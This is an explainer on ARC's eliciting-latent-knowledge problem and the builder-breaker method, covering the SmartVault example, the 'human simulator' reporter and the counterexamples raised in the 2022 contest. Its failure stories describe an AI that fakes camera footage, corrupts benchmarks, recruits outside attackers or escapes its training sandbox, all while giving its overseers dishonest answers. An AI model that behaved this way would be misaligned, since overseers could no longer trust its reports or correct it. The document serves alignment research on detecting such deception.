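# The builder-breaker method and the prizes for eliciting latent knowledge

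## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to answer honestly about things it knows and its overseers cannot see. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed it under that name in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC works on the problem by alternating between two roles. A builder proposes a way of training the model, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that training produces a dishonest model. In early 2022 ARC ran a public contest along the same lines, with outsiders mostly acting as builders and ARC mostly as the breaker, and paid $274,000 for proposals.

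### The vault

The standard example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and many actuators, such as locks and traps. Operating the actuators together is too complicated for the owner, so the owner has an AI system do it.

The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether forecast footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast looks best.

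The search selects for footage that shows a safe diamond. Keeping the diamond safe produces that footage, but so does swapping in a fake or tampering with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the problem, a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens.

In each of these cases, the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond. To do so after a complicated theft, it must somehow represent the tampering in its computation, because the tampering is the reason the picture stays the same. In this sense, the predictor "knows" the diamond is gone. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a talk abstract posted by Gerlach, gives Christiano's simpler example of a video model that may compute the positions and velocities of objects because it needs them to predict the next frame. Such knowledge is latent because it is in the intermediate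 computation and never appears in the output.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knowledge", so they look for informal signs of it. The main sign is a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and improves the model's predictions by doing so.

Installing more cameras seems sensible to the three authors, but they would rather ask the predictor directly than rely on extra sensors. Sensors may stop helping once the plans are sophisticated enough, and an owner who needs ever more of them to guard the diamond against their own security system is in an unstable position.

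### A reporter and the two ways it can turn out

Questioning the predictor requires another component, which ARC calls the reporter. The reporter is a second output (a "head" in machine learning) attached to the predictor. It has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. If someone asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and the reporter honestly answers "no", the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

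The reporter has to learn this from examples. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour. A loss function scores each answer, with higher scores for worse answers, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the total. Training depends only on the loss, so anything the designers wanted but did not put into the loss has no effect.

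People have to supply the correct answers for training, so the natural strategy is to start with easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow what happens and any tampering is clumsy enough for them to notice. They train the reporter on questions about these scenes and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes nobody can follow.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants, answers with what the predictor knows to be true. The human simulator answers with what a person looking at the footage would believe. ARC's results post compares their answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in two worlds that look identical on camera.

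| World | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer a person would give from the footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes (correct) |
| Diamond stolen, camera faked | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) |

In the safe world both reporters match the label, so both get a perfect score. They also get a perfect score on a clumsy theft that leaves an empty pedestal on film, where both would answer "no". Whenever people can tell what happened, their beliefs match the truth, so the two reporters give the same answer.

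The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the footage is faked, and a person judging from the footage gets those cases wrong. If the designers leave such scenes out of the training data, the two reporters score exactly the same. If a few slip in with the wrong label, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces the mistake while the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, arguing that there are plausible ways to make them very rare and that the two reporters would still tie even with perfect labels.

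Training might well produce the direct translator despite the tie, but the data gives no reason to expect that over the human simulator. ARC wants a strategy that works in the worst case, so it counts this as a failure of the training strategy.

### Bayes nets and regularizers

So far the two reporters are only loosely described. To pin them down, ARC usually supposes that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net. This is a diagram in which every node stands for some fact ("Is the diamond in the room?", "What is the voltage on this wire?") and an arrow from one node to another means that the second fact depends on the first. Each node comes with the probabilities of its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

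P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

It is easy to run such a net forwards by starting at the top and drawing a value for each node in turn. Inference runs it backwards, from an observation to its likely causes, which can be very hard because it requires finding the best explanation among a huge number of candidates. In ARC's test case, the predictor fixes the nodes for the footage so far and for the planned actions, infers probabilities for everything else, and reads off the rest of the video. If the video will show a diamond only because a robber has interfered with the camera, the robber must appear somewhere in those probabilities.

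A person's net has different nodes from the predictor's. It may have a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have only a separate node for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator goes through these points, finds the diamond, and sets the person's node to match. The human simulator carries over only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and then does inference in the person's net to work out what someone would conclude from watching. Most of ARC's counterexamples rely on such differences between the two sets of concepts, which ARC calls ontology mismatches.

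Treating the predictor as one big Bayes net is a simplification, and nobody at ARC thinks a real neural network works that way. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the contest announcement, describes the Bayes net as one test case and mentions others, such as a predictor that makes deductions from premises a neural network has generated. The defence of the simplification is that it's a consistent way for a predictor to work, so a strategy meant to succeed however the predictor works has to succeed here too. It would also be odd if an honest reporter worked only when the predictor was messy.

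The direct translator and the human simulator can fit the data equally well, so training needs another way to favor one over the other. The usual tool is a regularizer, a term added to the loss that penalizes some property of the reporter, such as its complexity or the amount of computation it uses. If L(r) is the loss of a reporter r on the labelled questions and R(r) is the penalty, training minimizes L(r) + R(r). When L is the same for both reporters, training favors the one with the smaller R.

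A penalty on complexity may well favour the direct translator when the predictor is small, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator needs only a way to look up each human concept in the predictor's net. With a vast predictor, looking up those concepts can become so complicated that the penalty favours the simulator instead. In much of the game, the builder proposes cleverer versions of R and the breaker finds cases where they favour the wrong reporter.

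### What a solution would have to do

A solution starts from what ARC calls the unaligned benchmark, the model one would get by training the predictor for its ordinary task with no concern for honesty. Christiano and colleagues ask for a modified model that also answers questions, while doing the ordinary task about as well, running in about the same time, and taking a similar amount of computation to train. The model must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some alternative.

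Christiano had already built the limit on cost into the method in *My research methodology*, a post from earlier in 2021, where a story about an algorithm being uncompetitive is enough to reject it, just as a story about it deceiving its operators would be. If honest systems cost far more than dishonest ones, people will have strong incentives to build the dishonest ones, and someone may well do it. The problem would also be much easier without a limit. ARC expects that people could eventually understand the facts that only the predictor tracks, given enough time or enough help from AI assistants, so the hard case is the one where they can't do so within the budget.

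ARC also limits the problem to getting honest answers to straightforward questions, which already mean something to the person asking and have a right answer that would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. "Is the diamond in the room?" qualifies, unless someone has replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, since people could then reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond is still there. ARC excludes questions such as "How good are the consequences of this plan?"

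Cotra clarified this restriction in the comments under ARC's announcement of the report, explaining that the robber may use technology no person could follow, as long as people understand the outcome, a missing diamond. Christiano added that the fact can be unambiguous even if there is no sequence of actions by which a person could ever discover it.

The main reason for the restriction is that when a strategy fails on a borderline question, builder and breaker might never agree on whether the model really lied. A failure on the diamond question leaves no such doubt, and every strategy ARC had considered by then failed on clear cases like this one.

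The three authors also think there's a good chance that straightforward questions are enough for safety. People who stay alive, healthy and free to think can settle the harder questions later, and once it is debatable whether they are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. This second argument is much weaker. It assumes that keeping people safe is relatively easy for a capable AI, and it leaves out subtle manipulation, such as an advertisement chosen to lead its viewer, years later, to adopt values they would have rejected. The authors concede that an honest reporter of this restricted kind would not flag the advertisement, and they offer only a rough idea for handling it by other means.

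Charlie Steiner, another commenter under the announcement, was uneasy about the restriction itself. Steiner accepted picking out judgments that people are basically competent to make and eliciting the knowledge relevant to those, but saw a danger in assuming such competence for every judgment of interest until something breaks. What counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, and a strong optimizer may find situations where that model fails, so questions that seemed clear could become unclear. Christiano discussed the distinction between clear and unclear questions in a reply to a different commenter, Ramana Kumar, who had questioned how ARC was using the word "ambiguity". Christiano granted that ARC had no precise definition of an unambiguous case, but saw no pressing need for one while it was easy to find cases where the algorithms plainly failed.

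### Earlier work and a short chronology

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues say that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were interested in the problem long before it was called ELK, and that readers who find it important should give those researchers significant credit. The MIRI researchers called it ontology identification, the problem of mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human one so that goals stated in human terms still refer to something. The appendix also cites a discussion by Eliezer Yudkowsky of essentially the same bad reporter, and John Wentworth's "pointers problem", which Christiano and colleagues consider essentially equivalent to ontology identification. They claim to contribute a more precise statement of the problem, a wider range of possible approaches, and a clearer account of why it seems hard. They tie the problem to models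 trained by gradient descent, and they ask for less than the earlier work often did because they leave out the edge cases.

The main dates are these:

- **2021:** Christiano publishes *My research methodology*, which describes alternating between a plausible algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails.
- **December 2021:** ARC publishes the report on eliciting latent knowledge.
- **January to February 2022:** The contest runs. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, a first round covers proposals sent in before 14 January, and the final deadline is 15 February.
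- **March 2022:** The Alignment Research Center publishes the results, having received 197 proposals.

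## How a round between builder and breaker is played

Christiano played both roles himself in *My research methodology*, before the roles had names. There he wants to rule out egregious misalignment, his term for an AI that strategically deceives its operators and resists correction. He and his colleagues later split the work between a builder and a breaker and narrowed it to ELK, where the failure is a reporter that answers dishonestly.

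### The five steps

The strategy from the SmartVault example, training the reporter on questions people can answer with confidence, went through a full round like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train on the easy questions and hope that honesty carries over to the hard ones.
2. The breaker proposes a test case: the predictor and the people reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in this test case: the direct translator.
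4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead: the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible, either by asking for more detail until a contradiction turns up or by showing that training would find the good reporter after all.

Here the builder had no reply at the fifth step because both reporters score equally well. If the builder has a good reply, the strategy stands and the breaker has to find another test case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy, though in practice the players often go back to the third step first so that the builder can revise the desired reporter, sometimes with an idea from the breaker's bad reporter.

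Most rounds stay fairly vague. The builder usually starts with a general idea, such as labelling only the data people are sure about, which could lead to many training strategies. The breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. If that proves difficult, the builder fills in more details, which gives the breaker a more specific target. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal, expecting to be able to formalize it if anyone asks. If the breaker can't make a counterexample precise, the researchers take it as a sign that they trusted their intuitions too much.

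### From human feedback to imitative generalization

Christiano's examples in *My research methodology* cover several rounds in a row. The first algorithm is plain human feedback, which works like the SmartVault's planning system. In the failure story, the model that predicts the footage captures more about the world than the people rating the footage understand. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model clearly predicts but people can't see. These plans gain enough influence to take over the cameras and show fake footage, which can look better than any real future, so the search chooses one of them.

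Christiano thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. The method only requires that the story not contradict what he knows about the world. He checks this by making the story more concrete. The AI might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If its task was to design a computing cluster, it might corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. The story still makes sense with these details, so he rules out human feedback.

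In the second algorithm, the raters get help from AI assistants, which are trained through iterated amplification or related schemes, such as debate between AIs, to point out consequences of a plan that the raters would have missed. In the new failure story, gradient descent trained the predictor by searching through a huge number of possible models of the physical world and settling on a good one, which also predicts things off camera, such as what code is running on somebody's computer. That search took far more computation than the trained AI can do when it runs, and its intermediate results are too numerous and complex to store in the AI's parameters. Nobody can break the search into pieces for the assistants, so they can't explain what the predictor has learned. Designers who refuse to rely on the predictor lose out to competitors who do, while designers who rely on it are back with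 a system that may hack the cameras off screen.

Imitative generalization, the third algorithm, tries to avoid this by searching only among models of the world that people can understand, perhaps with AI assistance. It looks for a model z that seems plausible to people and also lets them predict the data. Roughly, it maximizes

log P(z) + log P(data | z)

where P(z) is how plausible people find the model and P(data | z) is how well they can predict the data with it.

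In Christiano's first story against it, the best model describes the world in atoms, and the video data can easily be read off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. People could then predict the video perfectly without knowing how atoms relate to anything they care about. Adding that knowledge to z would lower the first term, since a longer list of claims is less probable, and would leave the second term unchanged. The search therefore leaves it out, and people can use the resulting model to predict the footage but not to find out whether someone has tampered with the camera.

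This story turned out to be inconsistent. The computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, and it can't simulate itself in full physical detail. Christiano calls this "a temporary sigh of relief", because the story can be repaired. In the repaired version, the AI models parts of the world roughly, using high-level shortcuts, but its concepts may still be lower-level than human ones, or just alien. Including the facts that connect its concepts to human ones would again take extra resources without improving any prediction. Christiano found no contradiction in this version and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

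A commenter under the post asked why the people wouldn't notice that they couldn't predict the things they cared about and send the AI back to search again. In the game, this is an incomplete move for the builder, because the same search with the same objective would return the same model. The builder would have to say what the new search should reward. ELK begins at about this point, when people have a model that predicts well and need a way to ask it about the diamond.

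### What to do at each stage, and when to stop

Christiano keeps a "stable" of possible algorithms and possible failure stories. His next step depends on how the two compare.

| State of play | Next step |
|---|---|
| A class of algorithms has no known failure story | Look for a story that defeats the whole class |
| No such story comes to mind | Specify the algorithm in more detail, which makes failures easier to find |
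| The algorithm is precise and still has no failure story | Implement it and see how it works in practice |
| Every known algorithm looks doomed | Study the failure stories and design a new algorithm around them |
| Every known algorithm looks doomed and no new one comes to mind | Fill in the failure stories and check them for contradictions, with each other or with known facts |
| The stories hold up and there is still no new algorithm | Combine them into a general account of why alignment could be impossible |

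Checking the stories can also lead Christiano to add an assumption about the world and discard every story that violates it. His example is the "strategy-stealing" assumption, which is roughly that an AI can keep people safe while it gathers resources and keeps options open on their behalf. The safety of any algorithm that relies on such an assumption depends on the assumption being true.

The better of the two ways to finish is with a precise algorithm for which nobody can find a failure story. Even then, Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety, only some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to break the algorithm. A commenter pointed out that a failure story could exist even if nobody can think of one. Christiano replied that the distinction hardly matters until such an algorithm exists, which seemed a long way off. At that point, researchers would instead try to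 explain why no failure story is possible.

The process can also end with a general account of why alignment could be impossible, which Christiano counts as a second kind of victory. For ELK, this would be a test case that defeats every known strategy and undermines the intuition that an honest reporter should be possible. It could show which extra facts about real AI systems a working method would have to rely on.

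*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proves a result in this direction. No strategy that trains an agent by giving feedback and depends only on its behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. The obstacle is essentially the human simulator. The theorem is much narrower than the general account Christiano had in mind. It rules out only certainty, so such a strategy might still work most of the time. It also doesn't cover strategies that depend on the model's internals, including regularizers that penalize the reporter's computation, and Christiano and colleagues already thought in 2021 that looking beyond behaviour was probably necessary.

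### The odds and the speed

In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of reaching the first kind of ending for alignment as a whole. For ELK alone, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

Christiano says his optimism comes from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". The project had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier. He also thinks problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one. And an AI turning on its operators seems to him such an odd way for software to fail that people who understood what they were doing should be able to prevent it. But he concedes that the problem is far less precisely stated than an ordinary theoretical one, and he lists feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method. These intuitions are reasons to try the approach, but they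 give little support to any particular estimate of its odds. Christiano gave about even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming, and wanted experimental work to continue in parallel.

Christiano favors theory mostly because it is faster. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also consider very simple or extreme cases, since an algorithm meant to work everywhere has to work there too. Christiano and colleagues add that a theorist can check many strategies on paper while an experimenter is still building the first, and that theory can address problems that the models of 2021 were too weak to show.

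The commenter who distinguished the two kinds of success found the first reason misleading. A solution has to survive every plausible story, and ruling them all out would seem to require the understanding of the algorithm's behaviour that the shortcut avoids. Christiano answered that researchers can move quickly as long as failures are easy to find. That seems right, but it means that researchers can reject bad ideas quickly, while confirming a good one may be as slow as ever. Experiments would still have to establish, for instance, whether an aligned system costs 1.01 times as much as an unaligned one or 101 times as much. Christiano expects this applied work to eventually dwarf the theory, even if the theory produces a really good algorithm.

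Another drawback, according to the Alignment Research Center's short description of the method, is that a researcher who rejects every algorithm that could conceivably fail may completely miss strategies that work because real neural networks have some helpful structure.

### Which counterexamples count

A counterexample has to be possible, but it doesn't have to be likely. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who wrote *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* about the game, thinks outsiders can easily misread this. Someone who reads a lot of alignment research might conclude that the researchers are confident AI systems will "wirehead", meaning seize control of their own reward signal. Demski thinks this reader has mistaken a breaker's claim for a prediction, when the breaker claims only that the reward signal can't rule out a system that wireheads.

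The alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is good enough for him to go back to looking for algorithms. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". Shah saw a difficulty with this because designers can never fully control what a model learns, so a breaker could always say that the model will go wrong in some situation they failed to consider.

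Christiano accepts that as the start of a story, then asks what kind of model training produced, why it did well in training, and why it later does harm. He keeps adding details until he finds a contradiction or becomes convinced that someone could supply the remaining ones consistently. No description of a whole world is complete, so he has to stop somewhere, and he agreed with Shah that this takes discretion. Shah liked the method but didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's judgment. This is a weakness in a method meant to do what proof does in mathematics, because two careful people could disagree about who won a round.

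The standard is stricter for ELK. The breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A model probably understands a question if it can predict how people would answer many kinds of hypothetical questions about the words in it. The clearest evidence that it knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. A model meets all three conditions if its predictor foresees a convincing fake on camera but its reporter says the real diamond is still there.

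The builder loses even if the breaker's scenario is far-fetched. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, one scenario has an AI fill the world with tiny machines that fake whatever people might check. If someone breaks an egg, the machines imitate the sound of the shell cracking and make a yolk on the spot. ARC puts the burden on the builder to prove that this is impossible, but the scenario only counts if the overseers can't notice anything suspicious in the actions that build the machines.

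The builder has some protection. If the breaker's simplified picture of human reasoning leaves out something important, the builder can point to it and demand a test case that includes it. Christiano and colleagues also set aside silly reporters, such as one that answers honestly until 2022 and then says "banana", because they expect ordinary regularization to deal with them.

The breaker introduces Bayes nets as one way the predictor might reason. The training strategies in the report on ELK don't depend on them. A builder who found a strategy that worked for Bayes nets would win only that round, because the breaker could then propose a predictor that reasons in some other way. An earlier draft of the report used a wider range of predictors, but ARC found that none of them changed the situation much.

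A single counterexample is enough in principle to defeat a strategy, but ARC chooses which ones a builder has to face first, based on which difficulties it considers central. A commenter on the contest announcement described cases in which the reporter breaks out of the isolated environment meant to contain it during training. Christiano agreed that in the worst case this would defeat all of the report's proposals, but he wanted to leave it for later and said that an entry with no other flaw would definitely win $50,000. He admitted that choosing which counterexamples to take first was "a complicated aesthetic judgment", and that it isn't obvious how to define the problem to exclude these cases without also excluding other difficulties that ARC does want to solve.

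### Relatives of the game

Computer scientists have an automated version of the same loop, as a commenter on Christiano's post noted. Counterexample-guided synthesis looks for an object x that has some property P whatever the circumstances y:

∃x ∀y P(x, y)

The program guesses an x and searches for a y that breaks it. It adds that y to a list, finds a new x that works for everything on the list, and repeats until it can find no more failures. In ARC's game, x is a training strategy, y is a possible world, and P(x, y) means that the strategy is safe in that world. ARC built its contest around such a list, asking for strategies that handled every counterexample described so far. The program may be able to establish that no y breaks its latest x, but ARC can only report that nobody has thought of a counterexample to the latest strategy.

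Another commenter on the same post was reminded of Nancy Lynch, who studies distributed computing, in which many computers have to coordinate. Her 1989 paper *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* describes alternating between trying to solve a problem and trying to prove it unsolvable, switching whenever she and her colleagues got stuck. Working only on the impossibility proof is unwise, since the task may turn out to be possible. Lynch also counts proofs that a task can't be done within certain resource limits as impossibility results. ARC would need a similar kind of result, because it asks whether an honest model can use about as few resources as a dishonest one. But while Lynch could finish with a proof on either side, ARC can't prove anything about its problem without a formal definition, which it doesn't have.

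Demski prefers to see the game as cooperative. Both players want a plan that works, but the builder guards against giving up on a good plan while the breaker guards against accepting a bad one. A good breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. Plans and objections start out informal, and the objections become more technical as the plans improve. Demski takes a fiddly technical objection as a good sign, since a breaker who could see that the whole idea was doomed should have said so. Demski also thinks the game doesn't require worst-case reasoning. Replying to Alex Turner, who had objected that it misdirects research, Demski imagined a builder whose plan needs at least one coin to land heads. The objection that every coin might land tails is serious if there are ten coins, but the builder can reasonably dismiss it if there are billions.

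## The counterexamples that set the bar

By the time the contest opened, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a counterexample to every training strategy it had thought of. Most of these counterexamples come from the 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues, in which the builder looks first for better training data and then for a regularizer that favours the direct translator. ARC added several more in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a reply to ideas from outsiders. It then combined them into a single hard case that contest entries had to handle.

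### Labels from people who know more

The human simulator does well in the SmartVault training because the labels come from people watching the footage. The builder could instead have a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene, knowing what really happened.

Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42, and exploits 9. An observer checks for 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the same wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

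The breaker answers with a more thorough simulator, which does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net and so checks all hundred vulnerabilities. It misses the operator's trick only if the predictor misses it too, and then the direct translator also gets it wrong, so the two reporters again do equally well in training. They give different answers later, when the vault's AI exploits something no person knows, such as an obscure fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

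People could try to learn such facts with help from AI assistants that run experiments and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues call this "doing science" and assume that it goes as well as possible, with assistants that honestly describe whatever they find. The strategy is still too expensive to work, as it was in Christiano's own rounds, because people can adopt only the changes they understand, while gradient descent has no such limit. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds the way it does. The model that explains could easily be far more expensive to train, and the vault's AI can exploit whatever people haven't learned.

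This counterexample depends on a guess about gradient descent. A builder could overturn it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. Somewhat more help probably isn't enough, since ARC already imagined assistants with 10 to 100 times the usual computing time when it answered a question in the comments on its report. That much computing time is feasible because the reporter probably needs far fewer training examples than the predictor.

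The assistants do make the bad reporter's job harder. It can't simulate a person together with their assistants, because each assistant is as capable as the AI itself. Instead, it has to do the best inference it can in a human net that now contains everything people had time to learn. The builder can try to exploit this by making that inference require a lot of computation.

### Ontology mismatch

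Imitative generalization avoids the slow work of doing science, but the model it finds may use alien concepts, as in Christiano's last failure story. In the worst case, that model has no nodes for "diamond" or "robber". It might also keep the old names but change what they mean, which could be even worse because people might not notice.

The simplest example of an ontology mismatch is an AI that models the world in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but don't expect it to come up much in practice. An AI could also work at a higher level than people do, predicting society from alien principles about memes without referring to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messy mismatch that fits neither description. Researchers looking inside the large language models of 2021 recognised some structures but couldn't recognise many others, and some of the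 unfamiliar computation may have no short explanation.

Translation may still be possible despite a mismatch. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a scenario in which aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program, along with the software that turns it into video. Working out the program from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the running program to study, people might match its parts to everyday objects within a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they found it. But a builder has to say how they would recognise the right match for any model the breaker might choose. A naive search for a mapping that gives good answers might find the human simulator again.

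### Penalties that favour the wrong reporter

If the data can't distinguish between the two reporters, a regularizer has to do so. The simplest regularizer, a penalty on complexity, fails when the predictor is very large.

Christiano and colleagues make this precise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, while the predictor tracks individual cells. The people infer objects from changes in these counts. One type of object has five cells and moves diagonally, and active regions emit one on 2% of time steps.

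To report whether an object is at some location, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up. If a typical object has k cells, the description of these patterns grows in proportion to k. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and their description grows more slowly than k. The translator is therefore more complex than the simulator when objects are large enough. Training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are, reduces the number of patterns but doesn't limit how complex each pattern can be.

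**Computation time.** Penalizing computation seems more promising, because the human simulator has to do inference in the whole human net to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. This advantage might even grow as the predictor grows. But looking up an answer in a net with 10¹³ nodes could also take a lot of computation, even if each node takes little work.

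In the breaker's case, the inference needed in training is easy, so the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation while the direct translator needs more and more. To favor the translator, the builder needs questions that are hard to answer from the footage but easy for a reporter that can look up what happened. Questions about encrypted messages don't help, because recovering a message from its encrypted form can take a prohibitive amount of computation for the translator as well.

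Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a dataset made of such questions, but they found this counterexample much more hopeful for the builder than the earlier ones. A commenter asked whether a similar argument would rescue the complexity penalty. ARC thought it might, but saw less promise there, because someone could plausibly generate harder and harder computations without limit, whereas there may be a limit to how complex the best theory people can reach by doing science gets.

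**Downstream variables.** The predicted video comes at the very end of the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs it, but the direct translator can read off the diamond's location earlier. This suggests charging the reporter for all the work that went into the values it reads, as well as for its own work:

R(r) = cost of computing the values r reads + cost of running r

Without the second term, the reporter could read only the predictor's raw inputs and redo all of its reasoning without penalty. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips long after the robber has left. The direct translator can answer "no" once the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator needs the rest of the video to determine whether people will see the rip.

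A reporter under this penalty gains by stopping early. An honest reporter stops once it has established where the diamond is. A bad one can answer "safe" and stop as soon as it can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. For example, a robber might first rig the camera to show a safe diamond forever, then go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, it's clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen. The bad reporter answers "safe" at that point and incurs a smaller penalty than the honest one. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, training can favour it.

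**Working with many predictors.** A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would give meaningless answers on a predictor with different nodes. The human simulator reads only the nodes for the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. The builder can therefore penalize a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

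A dictionary between two languages contains a lot of information about both, and the translator's parameters likewise help to describe the predictor. If this saves enough parameters in the predictor, the predictor and translator together may need fewer than the predictor and simulator.

The breaker's reporter memorizes the predictor it is meant to work with. Before each answer, it spot-checks a random part of the actual predictor against the memorized one and outputs nonsense if they differ. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the human simulator. It works with only one predictor, so it gets the best possible score on the new term, and it uses hardly any extra computation. It needs parameters to store the predictor's description, but relatively few if the predictor is like a simulation of physics, where vast numbers of atoms follow the same few laws.

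**Consistency across inputs.** Training could also check the reporter's answers across many different scenes for patterns that reveal a human simulator. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, some plans have a harmless-looking property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. The predictor assigns these plans a 49% chance of faking the footage and a 1% chance of really stopping the robber. People don't see why X matters, so they put both chances at 1%.

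People therefore expect the diamond to look safe about 2% of the time, but it actually looks safe about 50% of the time. Whenever it does, the human simulator considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely. Over all plans with property X, the two reporters give these probabilities:

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Robber really stopped | 1% | 25% |
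| Both, if they were independent | 0.5% | 6% |
| Both, according to the reporter | 0.5% | Under 1% |

The human simulator rarely reports both at once, because either one is enough to explain the picture. The builder can penalize this suspicious lack of overlap.

The breaker can have the bad reporter start from the simulator's answers and adjust them until the pattern disappears. To know which way to adjust them, the reporter has to know where people's expectations are wrong. Running the predictor over and over to find out would take a lot of compute. But if the human net has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might reveal the same errors with a tiny fraction of the compute. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this argument far from watertight and says some other consistency check could well give the direct translator a large advantage.

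A penalty that fails in the worst case may still be useful. Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They think a single report of tampering should outweigh reassurance from the other reporters, provided that nobody has trained the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of it. They still expect this approach to fail for large models that learn or plan internally.

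### More sensors and more experiments

David Dalrymple, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell suggested other approaches, which the Alignment Research Center restated and tried to break. Some rely on finding a sensor or an experiment that would expose the tampering. Others rely on hidden tampering resembling tampering that people can see.

**Held-out sensors.** The owner could install extra microphones or seismographs and never ask the predictor to forecast their readings. People would see these readings before labelling a scene, so they might notice tampering that the main camera missed. In ARC's counterexample, the human simulator learns to predict the extra readings too, and answers as a person who had seen everything would. It might notice the sensors or infer them from what the owner has done before. It doesn't need to know exactly which sensors exist, because it can include any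 it is unsure about.

**Hypothetical sensors.** The owner could instead place sensors at random and train a model to predict the reading from a description of any sensor. People could then ask for readings from many sensors that nobody has built. But every sensor in the training data was real. If the model can infer that a described sensor doesn't exist, it may predict what would follow from somebody typing something odd into the dataset, rather than what the sensor would have shown.

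Even a perfect model of this kind might not help. If the AI searches for sensors and tampers with every one it finds, it would have tampered with the hypothetical one too, so the correct prediction may be the tampered reading. The tiny machines that can fake a breaking egg could fool almost any sensor.

**New experiments.** Another AI could propose an experiment after the fact, such as building an X-ray machine to show that the pedestal is empty. Kumar had suggested something similar in the comments on ARC's report. The model would get an extra output for proposing experiments, and an experiment would score highly if people confidently mispredicted its result. If the model could find such an experiment, something was probably wrong.

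Mark Xu replied that a capable AI can always find one. For example, mixing a thousand chemicals might produce self-replicating clumps of protein. People who expected nothing to happen would be surprised but would learn nothing about the diamond. Ruling out complicated experiments would also rule out the imaging needed to recognise a good fake. After further objections from ARC, Kumar agreed that the problems seemed real.

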